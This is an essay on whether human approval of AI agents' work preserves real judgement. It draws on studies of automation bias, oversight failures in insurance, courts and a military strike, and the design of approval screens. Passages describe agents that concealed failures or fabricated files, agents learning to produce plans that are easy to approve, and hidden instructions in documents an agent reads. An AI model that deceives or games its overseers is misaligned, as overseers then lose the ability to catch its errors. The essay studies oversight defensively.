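Xu offers a plausible reason in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. An expert can compare an explanation with what they already know, but a less experienced reader may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. If so, as deciders' knowledge fades, they will find justifications more persuasive and be less able to judge them.

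People may also not realise when advice has harmed them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, found that AI improved accuracy overall. It also found that both the 65 students who improved and the 26 who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did those whose accuracy didn't change. Asking deciders whether the agent's reasons helped them would therefore be a poor way to find out.

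### What justifications are good for

The best evidence in favour of justifications comes from Spitzer and colleagues, who randomly assigned 101 radiologists to different kinds of AI help. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. They weren't noticeably more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, adopting about 30% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 25% to 31% among radiologists who saw little or no explanation.

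Some of the gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for this statistically, but disappeared when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found a smaller benefit among 76 dermatologists, who scored 82.7% with explained advice and 79.9% with unexplained advice. Thirty-four improved and 20 got worse.

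AI-written material may also harm doctors' judgement less in real clinics than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had received such material before a consultation with notes by doctors who hadn't. A classifier could barely tell them apart, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the AI. However, this comparison could easily miss an occasional serious error that a doctor had accepted.

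Justifications also save time by showing the reader which records and calculations matter, and they expose claims that someone can check. If the water-plant agent had sent only the number 45, the supervisor wouldn't have known that it assumed an alkalinity of 60. A date beside that figure would have shown that the reading came from before the storm. Suppose details like this revealed half of the 50 faulty plans in every 1,000 and raised no false alarms. Then 25 of the remaining 975 plans would be faulty, and the risk would fall from 5% to about 2.6%. Justifications lower the risk this way only if they look different when the plan is faulty, and if the reader knows enough to notice.

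The effort of checking also matters. Sánchez suggests that AI helps with mammograms and colonoscopies partly because a doctor can simply look at the place it has marked. Checking an open-ended diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The supervisor can at least use the jar test. A legal strategy or a reorganisation plan may have no such test, so the reader has to rely more on how persuasive the reasons are.

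Finally, a justification leaves a record. If the water turns acidic, investigators can see which figure the agent used and correct the procedure that allowed it to use an old reading. But the record covers only the agent's reasons. Sánchez cites a recommendation that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an AI's advice, giving a reason other than that it came from the AI. A supervisor who wrote "alkalinity retested at 7:10, result 20" would leave evidence of their own judgement, which a signature under the agent's page does not provide.

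## Does reserving the final action for a human preserve judgement?

A signature on an order prepared by an AI agent proves that someone could have refused the order, but not that they judged it. The experiments on catch rates give little reason to assume that they did. Reserving the final action for a human still has advantages, several of which hardly depend on that person's judgement.

### What the rule adds

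Waiting for a person's approval gives other information time to arrive. If an alum dosing order waits half an hour for a supervisor's signature, the laboratory may phone in the meantime with the new alkalinity result and ask the supervisor to hold the order. The supervisor can do so without understanding how alum dosing works.

Approval also limits how far one mistake can spread. Suppose a company runs the same agent at 500 plants, and a software update makes it misread alkalinity at all of them. If one control room approves every order and spends three minutes on each, it releases 20 an hour. If the first plant's water turns acidic after an hour, about 20 plants will have received the bad dose, whereas all 500 could have received it without approval.

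Finally, the rule makes an identifiable person responsible for the result. Sánchez contrasts a diagnosis by an identified, licensed clinician with one by an AI system, where responsibility is spread among developers, deploying organisations and users. When one person is responsible, anyone who wants to appeal knows whom to ask, and the decider has a reason to take care.

| What the rule adds | Does the decider have to understand the work? | What can remove the benefit |
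|---|---|---|
| Delay | No, if someone else can raise the alarm | Deadlines and long queues |
| A veto | Only for faults that nobody else reports | Managers who reissue rejected orders |
| A limit on speed and scale | No | Batch approval, or many approvers working at once |
| A named person who answers for the result | No, but blame is fair only if the person could have known better | Several people who each assume that another has checked |

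### Legitimacy, blame and wear

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. People can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. Requiring human oversight also legitimises faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can answer its critics by pointing to the caseworker who makes the final decision. That caseworker also takes the blame when an error gets through.

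Green would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and get public approval before adopting it. The survey predates AI agents, but the kind of policy it criticises persists. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes a human in the loop as fast becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test than the one about ability, because nobody can observe which algorithms agencies would have rejected without the reassurance of human oversight.

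In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how, after an accident, a person can take the blame for a machine they could barely control, which protects the machine's reputation. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and operators inferred the level from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the trouble. Newspapers still blamed human error, and a presidential commission concluded that "except for human failures" the accident would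 have been minor.

The operators did make mistakes, and two famous accidents (the other is Air France 447) can't show how often the wrong party is blamed. But they do show how the last benefit in the table can backfire, because a company that can blame the approver has less reason to repair the agent. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, proposes that the companies that build and deploy agents share responsibility for oversight with the user.

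Mitchell and colleagues add that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who use agents for long periods lose the skills and critical habits that oversight requires. The phrase is slightly wrong about the cause, which is that the agent prepares the orders. A supervisor would lose at least as much skill if the agent also carried them out without asking. This is therefore a reason not to rely on approval to catch errors, but it isn't a reason to abolish approval.

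They also describe how hasty approvals could make later agents harder to oversee:

1. A tired overseer approves a faulty plan because its reasons read well.
2. The developer counts the approval as a success and uses it in training.
3. The agent learns to produce more of what people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
4. The next overseer finds less to question and approves faster.

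If a developer trains an AI on customers' approvals, an approver who catches a fifth of the faulty plans would reward the AI for the other four fifths. The developer could cause this unintentionally by using approval as a stand-in for careful checking. Mitchell and colleagues call this feedback loop "potential" and have no measurements of it. A water plant whose contract forbids training on its approvals would not contribute to the loop.

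The paper answers three objections. One is that the harm is modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. The difference is real, but the evidence of harm they cite here is users' own reports and a study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which measures whether people catch fewer errors. The colonoscopy studies come closer to measuring this, but their results conflict.

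The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that using an explanation requires the same skills that are fading, and that no display can relieve the fatigue of a long session of approvals.

Others object that well-aligned AI, which reliably does what people want, will make oversight unnecessary. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that developers often pursue it by training on human ratings, which worn-out raters would corrupt. This reply is good as long as alignment depends on those ratings, but it is weaker when an agent has proved better than people by an independent measure, such as water quality.

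### Signatures at 1.2 seconds

Many American states require a company doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna signed denials in batches, after a computer flagged claims for tests and treatments that weren't on Cigna's accepted list for the patient's illness. One former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to sign 50. Internal documents showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

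The list used fixed rules, not generative AI, but the work was divided as it is in reserved execution. At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full time for the two months. The executive who developed the system said that individual review would have meant hiring many more doctors.

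Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said the system was meant to speed up payment. Former Cigna doctors said the figures in the documents were denials. Two members have since sued, according to The Hospitalist.

The approvers were qualified doctors, so incompetence doesn't explain what happened. They never opened the patient's file, and Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared. Batch signing also removed the delay and the limit on scale. Only a name on the letter and a right to appeal remained. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld it. An outside reviewer who read the medical record overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000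 denials would stand without anyone having read the file.

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) states the constraint on review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items to review, L is the time needed to review each one properly, and C is the reviewers' available time. When V × L exceeds C, reviewers must skip or skim items. Naito cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them less time for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less valid on average. Hiring helps only for a while if the volume keeps growing. A workload that rises by 30% a year offsets a doubling of reviewers in 2.6 years if capacity does not otherwise grow. This part of the argument applies to places where outsiders can submit as much as they like, such as courts, but not to a water plant, where the weather largely determines the number of dosing orders.

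### Cases that never existed

Judges in many American state courts rely on lawyers to draft their orders (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases*, 2025). In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order citing two cases that don't exist. On appeal, Judge Watkins found in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025) that the husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted the order and had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. The appeal court suspected generative AI but made no finding about who or what had inserted the fake cases. It vacated the order and fined the lawyer $2,500, after finding that 11 of the 15 citations in the lawyer's appeal brief were invented or irrelevant.

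Two people with legal training had therefore put their names to the order. The error came to light because the wife, who had a strong reason to check the order, challenged it. A third check by someone on the same side might have added little.

A federal judge in Mississippi had a similar failure with no outside lawyer involved. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that a restraining order of July 2025 named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and cited declarations from four people who may not exist. The judge explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on a draft, which reached the public docket without the usual review, and called this "a lapse in human oversight". The state's lawyers reported the errors within two days. The corrected order still cited a case that doesn't exist,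 and in October 2026 an appeal court gave the lawsuit to another judge.

Looking up a case takes a minute and very little expertise. These errors got through because nobody with authority over the order looked up the cases, so more legal training for judges would be a poor remedy. A judge in Fulton County, Georgia, responded with a rule instead. *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Emadi, 2026) covers both lawyers' briefs and the proposed orders they draft. A certificate is one more signature, but unlike a general duty to review, it assigns a particular check to a particular person.

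### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike on a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab killed more than 100 children. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that the findings of a preliminary American investigation contradicted President Trump's claim that Iran had hit the school. One of the two US officials it cited said the military had mistaken the school for part of the naval base next to it. A single official was also the source for the claim that the strike used long outdated coordinates from another defence agency.

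Accounts of why nobody caught the mistake differ. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the analyst's note and the military's systems didn't share information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that the targeting platform did carry warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if some of the people who approved the strike didn't know what the analyst had noticed and others saw the warnings and went ahead.

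The role of AI is less clear still. The Decoder says that Anthropic's model Claude, inside Palantir's Maven system, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. None of these accounts establishes that the school was one of them. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, relays a Bloomberg investigation of an unreleased Pentagon review. The review lists flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as causes, so the headline overstates what the review found about AI.

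Investigators gave their findings to US Central Command in April, according to KEYT, and Newsweek reported that the Pentagon hadn't released them by 26 November. Without the findings, outsiders can't tell how long anyone spent on each target, what the approvers saw, or whether they could have refused without penalty. A thousand suggestions in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but the time available to review each one depends on how many people were reviewing them.

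If the reports of outdated coordinates are right, the error resembles the one at the water plant, where the alkalinity figure was out of date. A patient could appeal against Cigna's decision, and the wife in Georgia could ask a higher court to set the order aside. But nobody outside the chain of command could contest the strike beforehand, and no one could reverse it afterwards, so the people who approved it had to catch any error themselves.

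### What European law requires

The EU AI Act addresses some of these failures for high-risk systems. Article 14 mainly concerns the companies that build them, which must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Gaube and colleagues describe the article as a way to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

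The Act therefore requires competence, which answers part of Green's criticism. But neither article sets a minimum rate for catching errors, a test of unassisted performance or an amount of practice. Article 26 may well require the plant to act if a supervisor's skills fade, but it doesn't specify how anyone would find out.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives both dates. An agent that doses drinking water could come under the earlier date if it counts as a safety component. The Act doesn't cover military systems.

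An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. According to the World Economic Forum commentary, regulators don't accept a token review as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and enough knowledge to weigh the relevant data. By that standard, a decision signed in 1.2 seconds would probably still count as fully automated.

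### If the AI decides better

The argument so far depends on a competent decider improving the result. If the agent doses water better than any supervisor could, keeping the supervisor competent may cost money and add mistakes.

The broadest evidence for this objection comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to outperform both where people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. The losses were mainly in tasks that required a decision, as approving work does.

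Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Access to GPT-4 barely helped the doctors, even though GPT-4 scored 92% by itself.

Both results concern older AI. The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, and current models are far stronger than GPT-4, so the objection is probably stronger now on tasks like these. But the evidence for it is limited. In the trial's cases, somebody had already gathered and written down the facts, which is a large part of a doctor's work. And "whichever was better alone" is a demanding standard, because an organisation often can't know in advance whether the human or the AI will be better.

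Suppose also that a decider stops 44% of faulty plans and wrongly holds up 10% of sound ones, as the teaching experts did with an AI's scores. As the agent improves and a smaller share of its plans are faulty, the decider will stop fewer faulty plans and hold up more sound ones for every hundred reviewed.

| Faulty plans per 1,000 | Faulty plans stopped | Sound plans held up | Sound plans held up for each fault stopped |
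|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22 | 95 | About 4 |
| 5 | About 2 | About 100 | About 45 |

With the better agent, checking is worthwhile only if a fault does more harm than about 45 delays. Acidic drinking water clearly does that much harm, unlike a misfiled expense claim. Naito's partial answer is that when failures are severe, their total number matters more than their rate. If an agent's error rate halves while people use it for three times as many orders, the number of errors rises by half. But this doesn't show that a human check is the best way to reduce errors.

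Medicine already does without a human check in some narrow tasks. Sánchez describes an AI system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease with no specialist reviewing the images. In a trial of 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, which met the targets agreed with the American regulator. In a Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and had 44% fewer readings to do. That trial is good evidence for giving radiologists AI support, but it had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show what the radiologists added.

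### What a competent person can still add

A decider who is less accurate than the AI can still be useful if they make different mistakes. Suppose the AI is right in 92 of 100 cases, and a decider who works each case out independently is right in 74. If their errors are unrelated, the decider will be right in about six of the eight cases the AI gets wrong, and wrong in about 24 of the 92 it gets right. Overruling the AI at every disagreement would make the results worse. But sending only those 30 disagreements for a further check, such as a jar test, would catch about six of the AI's eight errors without checking all 100 cases.

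The real gain would be smaller, because questions that are hard for AI tend to be hard for people. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, Shi and colleagues' unaided raters were about 60% as accurate as they were overall. With a similar drop here, the decider would find three or four of the eight. The method also fails if the decider reads the AI's answer first and adopts it.

An AI that was better in testing may not stay better. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. Given one patient who had sepsis and one who didn't, it would have ranked the patient with sepsis as higher risk 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Routine use hadn't revealed how poor it was. The case is a reason not to trust an AI's reputation, and equally not to expect busy clinicians to notice its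 decline one patient at a time.

Outages are a simpler reason to keep people competent. A town still needs water when the agent is down, and the accountants who lost their software show how badly an unprepared organisation can do. Aviation and nuclear regulators license pilots and reactor operators partly so that they can handle such failures. This reason mostly disappears where work can safely wait for a day, and even a water plant may need only a few people on each shift who can dose by hand.

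Deception is harder to guard against with a second machine. An attacker might alter the laboratory record or hide instructions in a document that the agent reads. The agent itself may also mislead. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which agents concealed their failures by supplying unsupported results or fabricating files. A supervisor who only reads the file will be deceived too, but testing the river would give them information that neither the attacker nor the agent controls.

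Some choices have no correct answer for an AI to find. How much risk of bad water people should accept to avoid a shutdown depends on what they value and who bears the harm. The Cigna case suggests that the final signature is often the wrong place to make such choices. In 2014, Cigna officials considered adding a nerve test to the list. They estimated that this would reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim, but would raise some patients' bills. They decided to add it, and the doctors who later signed the denials had no part in that choice about values. People who want to keep such choices need to set the agent's objectives and limits, as well as approve its orders.

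Keeping people competent is therefore worthwhile only for some actions. If an organisation can easily reverse an action, and a later check reliably shows whether it was right, it may do better to let the agent act and inspect a sample. The case for a competent decider is strongest where harm is permanent, where the work can't stop during an outage, and where a person can check the plan against something other than the agent's own file. The hardest arrangement to defend is one in which a person must still approve the work but is no longer competent to judge it. Software could hold every order for half an hour and release no more than 20 an hour, and anyone who received a warning could press a stop button. An approver who no longer understands the orders would add little to these safeguards, apart from being a person to blame when something goes wrong.

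## How can prepared work be presented so that the decider still thinks?

A typical approval screen shows the agent's order, then its reasons, then a button to approve it. Even a supervisor who knows alum chemistry well may not use that knowledge, because clicking the button doesn't require it. Designers can show these items in a different sequence, or require people to do some of the thinking before they can approve. Researchers call such requirements cognitive forcing functions. Doctors and pilots used them long before AI, for example as checklists or a pause before a diagnosis.

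### Answering before the AI does

Committing first means that deciders record their own judgement before they see the AI's. It is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the measure for overseeing agents and add that it leaves a record for later audits.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested having people answer before seeing the AI's advice, alongside two milder measures. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and identified the right ingredient three-quarters of the time. Some participants answered first and could revise their answer once they saw the advice. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only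 if they clicked a button. For comparison, some got the advice and an explanation immediately, and others had no AI.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing measures recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. They didn't improve overall accuracy, and judging by the averages, people did about five points worse with them when the AI was right. The three measures produced similar results, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice over having them wait 30 seconds. A wait is easier to build, but it can help only if people use it to think about the problem.

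Participants tended to like the more helpful designs less. Those who trusted their version of the system more, or were keener to use it, did worse when the AI was wrong. But the average ratings were close. Willingness to use the system averaged 3.62 out of 5 with forcing measures and 3.78 without, which could be chance, and only the rating for complexity clearly differed. Still, an organisation that chose its approval screen by staff preference could easily choose the less safe one.

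Some people may also benefit more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy mental effort improved from 2% to 11% on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. The others went from 3% to 6%, a change that chance could explain. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient.

Experts reacted differently in *Who Goes First?* by Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022). Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's assessment together with the image, and others recorded a diagnosis before seeing it. Those who diagnosed first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their diagnosis when the AI's assessment differed. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so they rejected some correct assessments. But those who saw the AI's assessment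 immediately did only marginally better, because they also accepted its mistakes. For life-threatening findings, the order made little difference.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's didn't make the work take longer, but it made the AI seem less useful. It also made radiologists who disagreed with the AI less likely to want a colleague's opinion. That is a serious drawback, because disagreement between two independent judgements is a good reason to look again. An approval screen that makes people commit first should also require a further check, such as a jar test, whenever the two answers are far apart.

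*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes the same trade-off in other studies. People who see the AI's recommendation first decide faster and feel more confident, but rely on it too much. Experts who answer first make less use of advice, even when the AI is more accurate. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) proposes addressing this with software that estimates whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right about each case. The software asks for the person's answer first, or hides the AI's, only when the person is more likely to be right. For rare events such as a major storm, a water plant would have few past decisions to base that estimate on.

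### Evidence that the decider can check

Another option is to show the evidence and leave out the verdict, so that the decider has to draw the conclusion. *From Evidence to Decision* calls this approach evaluative AI. The best support for it is Jain and colleagues' finding that quotations alone helped raters without misleading them. Weighing the evidence takes the decider more time. When an agent prepares a finished order, the order contains the verdict, so the screen can only show the evidence first.

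An AI's verdict does not always do harm, though. The best example is from default judgments, which are rulings against people who never responded to a lawsuit. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles receive as many as 30,000 requests for such judgments in debt cases each year and spend about four minutes on each. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it, such as a debt too old to sue over.

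They then built an assistant with the help of the court's judges and attorneys. For each legal requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", explains why in a sentence or two, and links each quotation to the page it came from. Software looks up every quotation in the case file and discards those it can't find.

Sixty-six law students took 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Those who used it judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with about 88% for the others. They were also 25.9% faster, saving roughly a minute and a half per case.

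Much of the gain in accuracy came from reviewers raising fewer false alarms, but they also seem to have caught more of the defects. The results for each requirement add up to 67 of 89 defects caught by reviewers without the assistant and 75 by those with it. Six of the eight additional catches involved a single requirement, that a debt buyer may not ask for more than its original complaint did, so the assistant may not help as much with other defects.

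These defects were in the debt buyers' papers, which the AI did not help write. When the AI was wrong, reviewers caught most of its mistakes but accepted some on points that people working alone got right. The students had up to ten minutes per case and an explicit checklist, neither of which court staff normally have. The study therefore supports using AI to help people check documents, but it is weaker evidence that people can catch the AI's mistakes.

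The assistant probably worked well because its answers were easy to verify. A case file averages 55 pages, so finding the date of a last payment takes much longer than reading the one line that states it. The assistant cut errors on that requirement by 47%. A similar link at the water plant would take the supervisor to the laboratory entry of 60 milligrams per litre. Software that checks quotations would pass the entry because it is genuine. The supervisor would still have to notice its date.

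### The few choices that matter in a long run

Links help less when an agent has worked for hours and left a record too long to read. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, studied AI monitors that pick out the choices a person should check. Their method collects the agent's messages, actions and results, and notes where each came from. It then groups them by what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent reported. An AI model reads this organised record and lists the important choices, with the evidence for each.

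One of their tests used 100 real coding sessions. In most of them, the user had later objected to something the agent decided, and the monitors saw only what came before the objection. Eight models identified at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions from the raw record, and in 37% to 61% from the organised one. All eight improved, but the best still found none of the right evidence in about four sessions in ten.

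The team also added the method to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and tried it on five research tasks adapted from real problems. In one, the agent's checks of a connection to an outside service passed only because they reused a saved response. The agent reported that nobody had tested the live connection only when it used the method. An alkalinity figure from before the storm has the same kind of fault, and a monitor that compared the dates of readings with the weather might flag it.

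Five chosen cases are only a demonstration, and the study tested monitors but did not measure whether they help people decide better. A short list could do harm if readers assume everything else has been checked. But reading the full record may be worse, because a tired person could easily miss more than four problems in ten.

### Assumptions, limits and objections

Deciders can also question the plan. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating Buçinca's experiment with a language model. In the study, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts by GPT-4o for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of its plan. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed. A third did both,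 and a fourth only had to click Proceed.

People who named assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who imagined a failure. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that naming assumptions works best, but it didn't differ significantly from having no question. A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, suggests that naming assumptions made feedback less accurate than having no question did. However, that analysis reverses the order of all four groups in the raw results, as well as the difference between faulty and sound plans. The most likely explanation is that it mistakenly predicted inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. If so, naming assumptions made feedback more accurate than having no question did.

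Asking both questions didn't improve results over naming assumptions alone, although people found the pair more helpful than either question by itself. In separate interviews, several participants said the question about failure took more effort or interrupted their thinking. *Is That Clear?* (2026) gives some support for this general kind of question, citing evidence that questions which make people reason about a language model's answer help them spot flawed claims.

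GPT-4o also wrote the assumptions that participants could choose from. An agent that writes the options may leave out the assumption that matters, so the supervisor at the water plant should write an answer before seeing any suggestions.

The decider can do some of this thinking before there is a plan, by writing down the goal, the limits and the grounds for refusal before the agent starts. People find it harder to bend a standard that they set before seeing the answer. A written limit on turbulence and uncertainty, for example, would have held the computer's poor route around the storm to the same standard as the pilots' own. The evidence for this practice is thin. In another of Sun and colleagues' cases, a plan named two measures of success without saying which mattered more, so the agent asked and the user chose. Writing down the limits takes a few minutes and gives some false comfort,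 because a plan can meet all of them and still be wrong in a way nobody foresaw.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest offering several options instead of one to accept or reject, so that the decider has to compare them. Experiments in which people saw more than one answer have had mixed results. Whether this helps may depend largely on whether the options really differ. For example, doses of 43, 45 and 47 milligrams per litre are practically the same option, and all three are based on an alkalinity of 60.

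One option should be to change nothing, with its consequences spelled out. At the true alkalinity of 20, even the existing dose of 30 would use up 15 and leave only 5, so a supervisor who rejects the order and does nothing else still has a plant close to failure.

Finally, someone other than the drafting agent can prepare the case against the plan. Without an opponent, a court may fail to reject flawed requests. In the Los Angeles court, defendants respond in only 6% of debt cases, and the court rejected none of 92 randomly sampled requests for default judgment, though six had major defects. In the Georgia divorce case, by contrast, the wife's challenge exposed the invented citations.

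A critic needs different information from the AI that prepared the work, not only a different name. At the water plant, a laboratory technician with this morning's river sample would have such information. Mitchell and colleagues add that the reviewer shouldn't gain from approval. This kind of review takes another person's time, and colleagues may stop listening to a critic who objects to everything.

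### Having to defend the decision

People may think harder if they expect to have to explain their decisions. The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* describes a model by Dirk Lindebaum and three co-authors, published in the *Academy of Management Review* in 2026. In the model, managers under time pressure use generative AI as a shortcut and gradually lose the ability to work problems out themselves, which the researchers call epistemic de-skilling. Managers who know they must justify their decisions use the AI to test their own reasoning. When it can't explain its answer, they have to supply the missing reasons, which develops their judgement.

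The model is a theory and has not been tested by experiment. A consultant in Dunham's *AI can solve the problem. But what happens to the manager?* (2026) also points out that time pressure and accountability can occur together. A supervisor who has a queue of orders and is personally responsible for the water faces both, and will probably write short, defensive reasons unless the plant provides time to think. *Taming artificial intelligence* (Grote, Parker and Crowston, 2026) argues that an organisation should match accountability with control, because accountability motivates people to prevent harm and control enables them to do it.

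Deciders should have to give reasons for approvals as well as refusals, so that approving doesn't become the easier option, a risk Sterz and colleagues warned about.

### Redesigning the water plant's screen

The procedure below combines these measures for the dosing order after the storm. The times are rough estimates for an invented plant.

| Step | What happens | Supervisor's minutes |
|---|---|---|
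| 1. Terms | Before the agent starts, the supervisor writes the goal, the limits (such as at least 15 milligrams per litre of alkalinity left after dosing) and the grounds for refusal (such as a key reading from before the last heavy rain) | 3 |
| 2. Readings | The screen lists the readings with their dates and sources, but no dose. The supervisor retests any that are out of date | 6 |
| 3. Own estimate | The supervisor records a range of suitable doses and how the water should look an hour later | 2 |
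| 4. The order | The screen shows the agent's order beside the estimate, with the few choices that matter most and links to the evidence | 3 |
| 5. Weak point | The supervisor names the assumption that the order depends on most, and the first sign that it has failed | 2 |
| 6. Case against | A technician who hasn't read the agent's reasons runs a jar test and writes the strongest objection | 2, plus 30 for the technician |
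| 7. Decision | The supervisor chooses between the order, a real alternative and no change, and gives a reason | 2 |

The supervisor spends 20 minutes in total. The technician can start the jar test during step 2, so the whole procedure need not take much more than half an hour.

The supervisor should find the fault in step 2. The alkalinity reading was taken before the storm, so the supervisor has to repeat it. The result rules out the new dose, and even the existing dose leaves alkalinity below the limit. The supervisor refuses the order and asks for a plan that adds caustic soda. The rule about old readings would work even for a supervisor who had forgotten why alkalinity matters. If no rule covered the fault, the supervisor's own estimate and the jar test would each offer another chance to notice it.

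### Which decisions are worth twenty minutes

If an ordinary approval takes two minutes, the full procedure adds 48 minutes of staff time per order, or 80 hours for every 100 orders. If five of those orders are faulty and the procedure raises the catch rate by 19 percentage points, as forcing measures did in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, it stops about one more faulty order. Each additional fault stopped would take about 84 hours of work, or about 840 hours if only five orders in 1,000 were faulty.

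The 19 points come from online participants judging photographs of meals, so they give only a rough idea of the size of the effect. A fresh test would probably catch a much larger share of the faults caused by old readings. Even so, the full procedure is justified for an order that could turn a town's water acidic, but not for one that reschedules a filter inspection.

This procedure can't cover every order either. Twelve orders in a shift would take four hours, and the supervisor would start to skip steps. The plant could reserve it for orders that are hard to reverse, affect many people or arrive when conditions have changed. Simple triggers, such as a dose change of more than 20% or heavy rain since the last laboratory reading, are safest because they don't depend on the agent's judgment of what is important. The storm order meets both of these. For a routine adjustment, the supervisor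 could check the dates of the readings and estimate the dose before seeing the agent's figure. These two steps might take three minutes.

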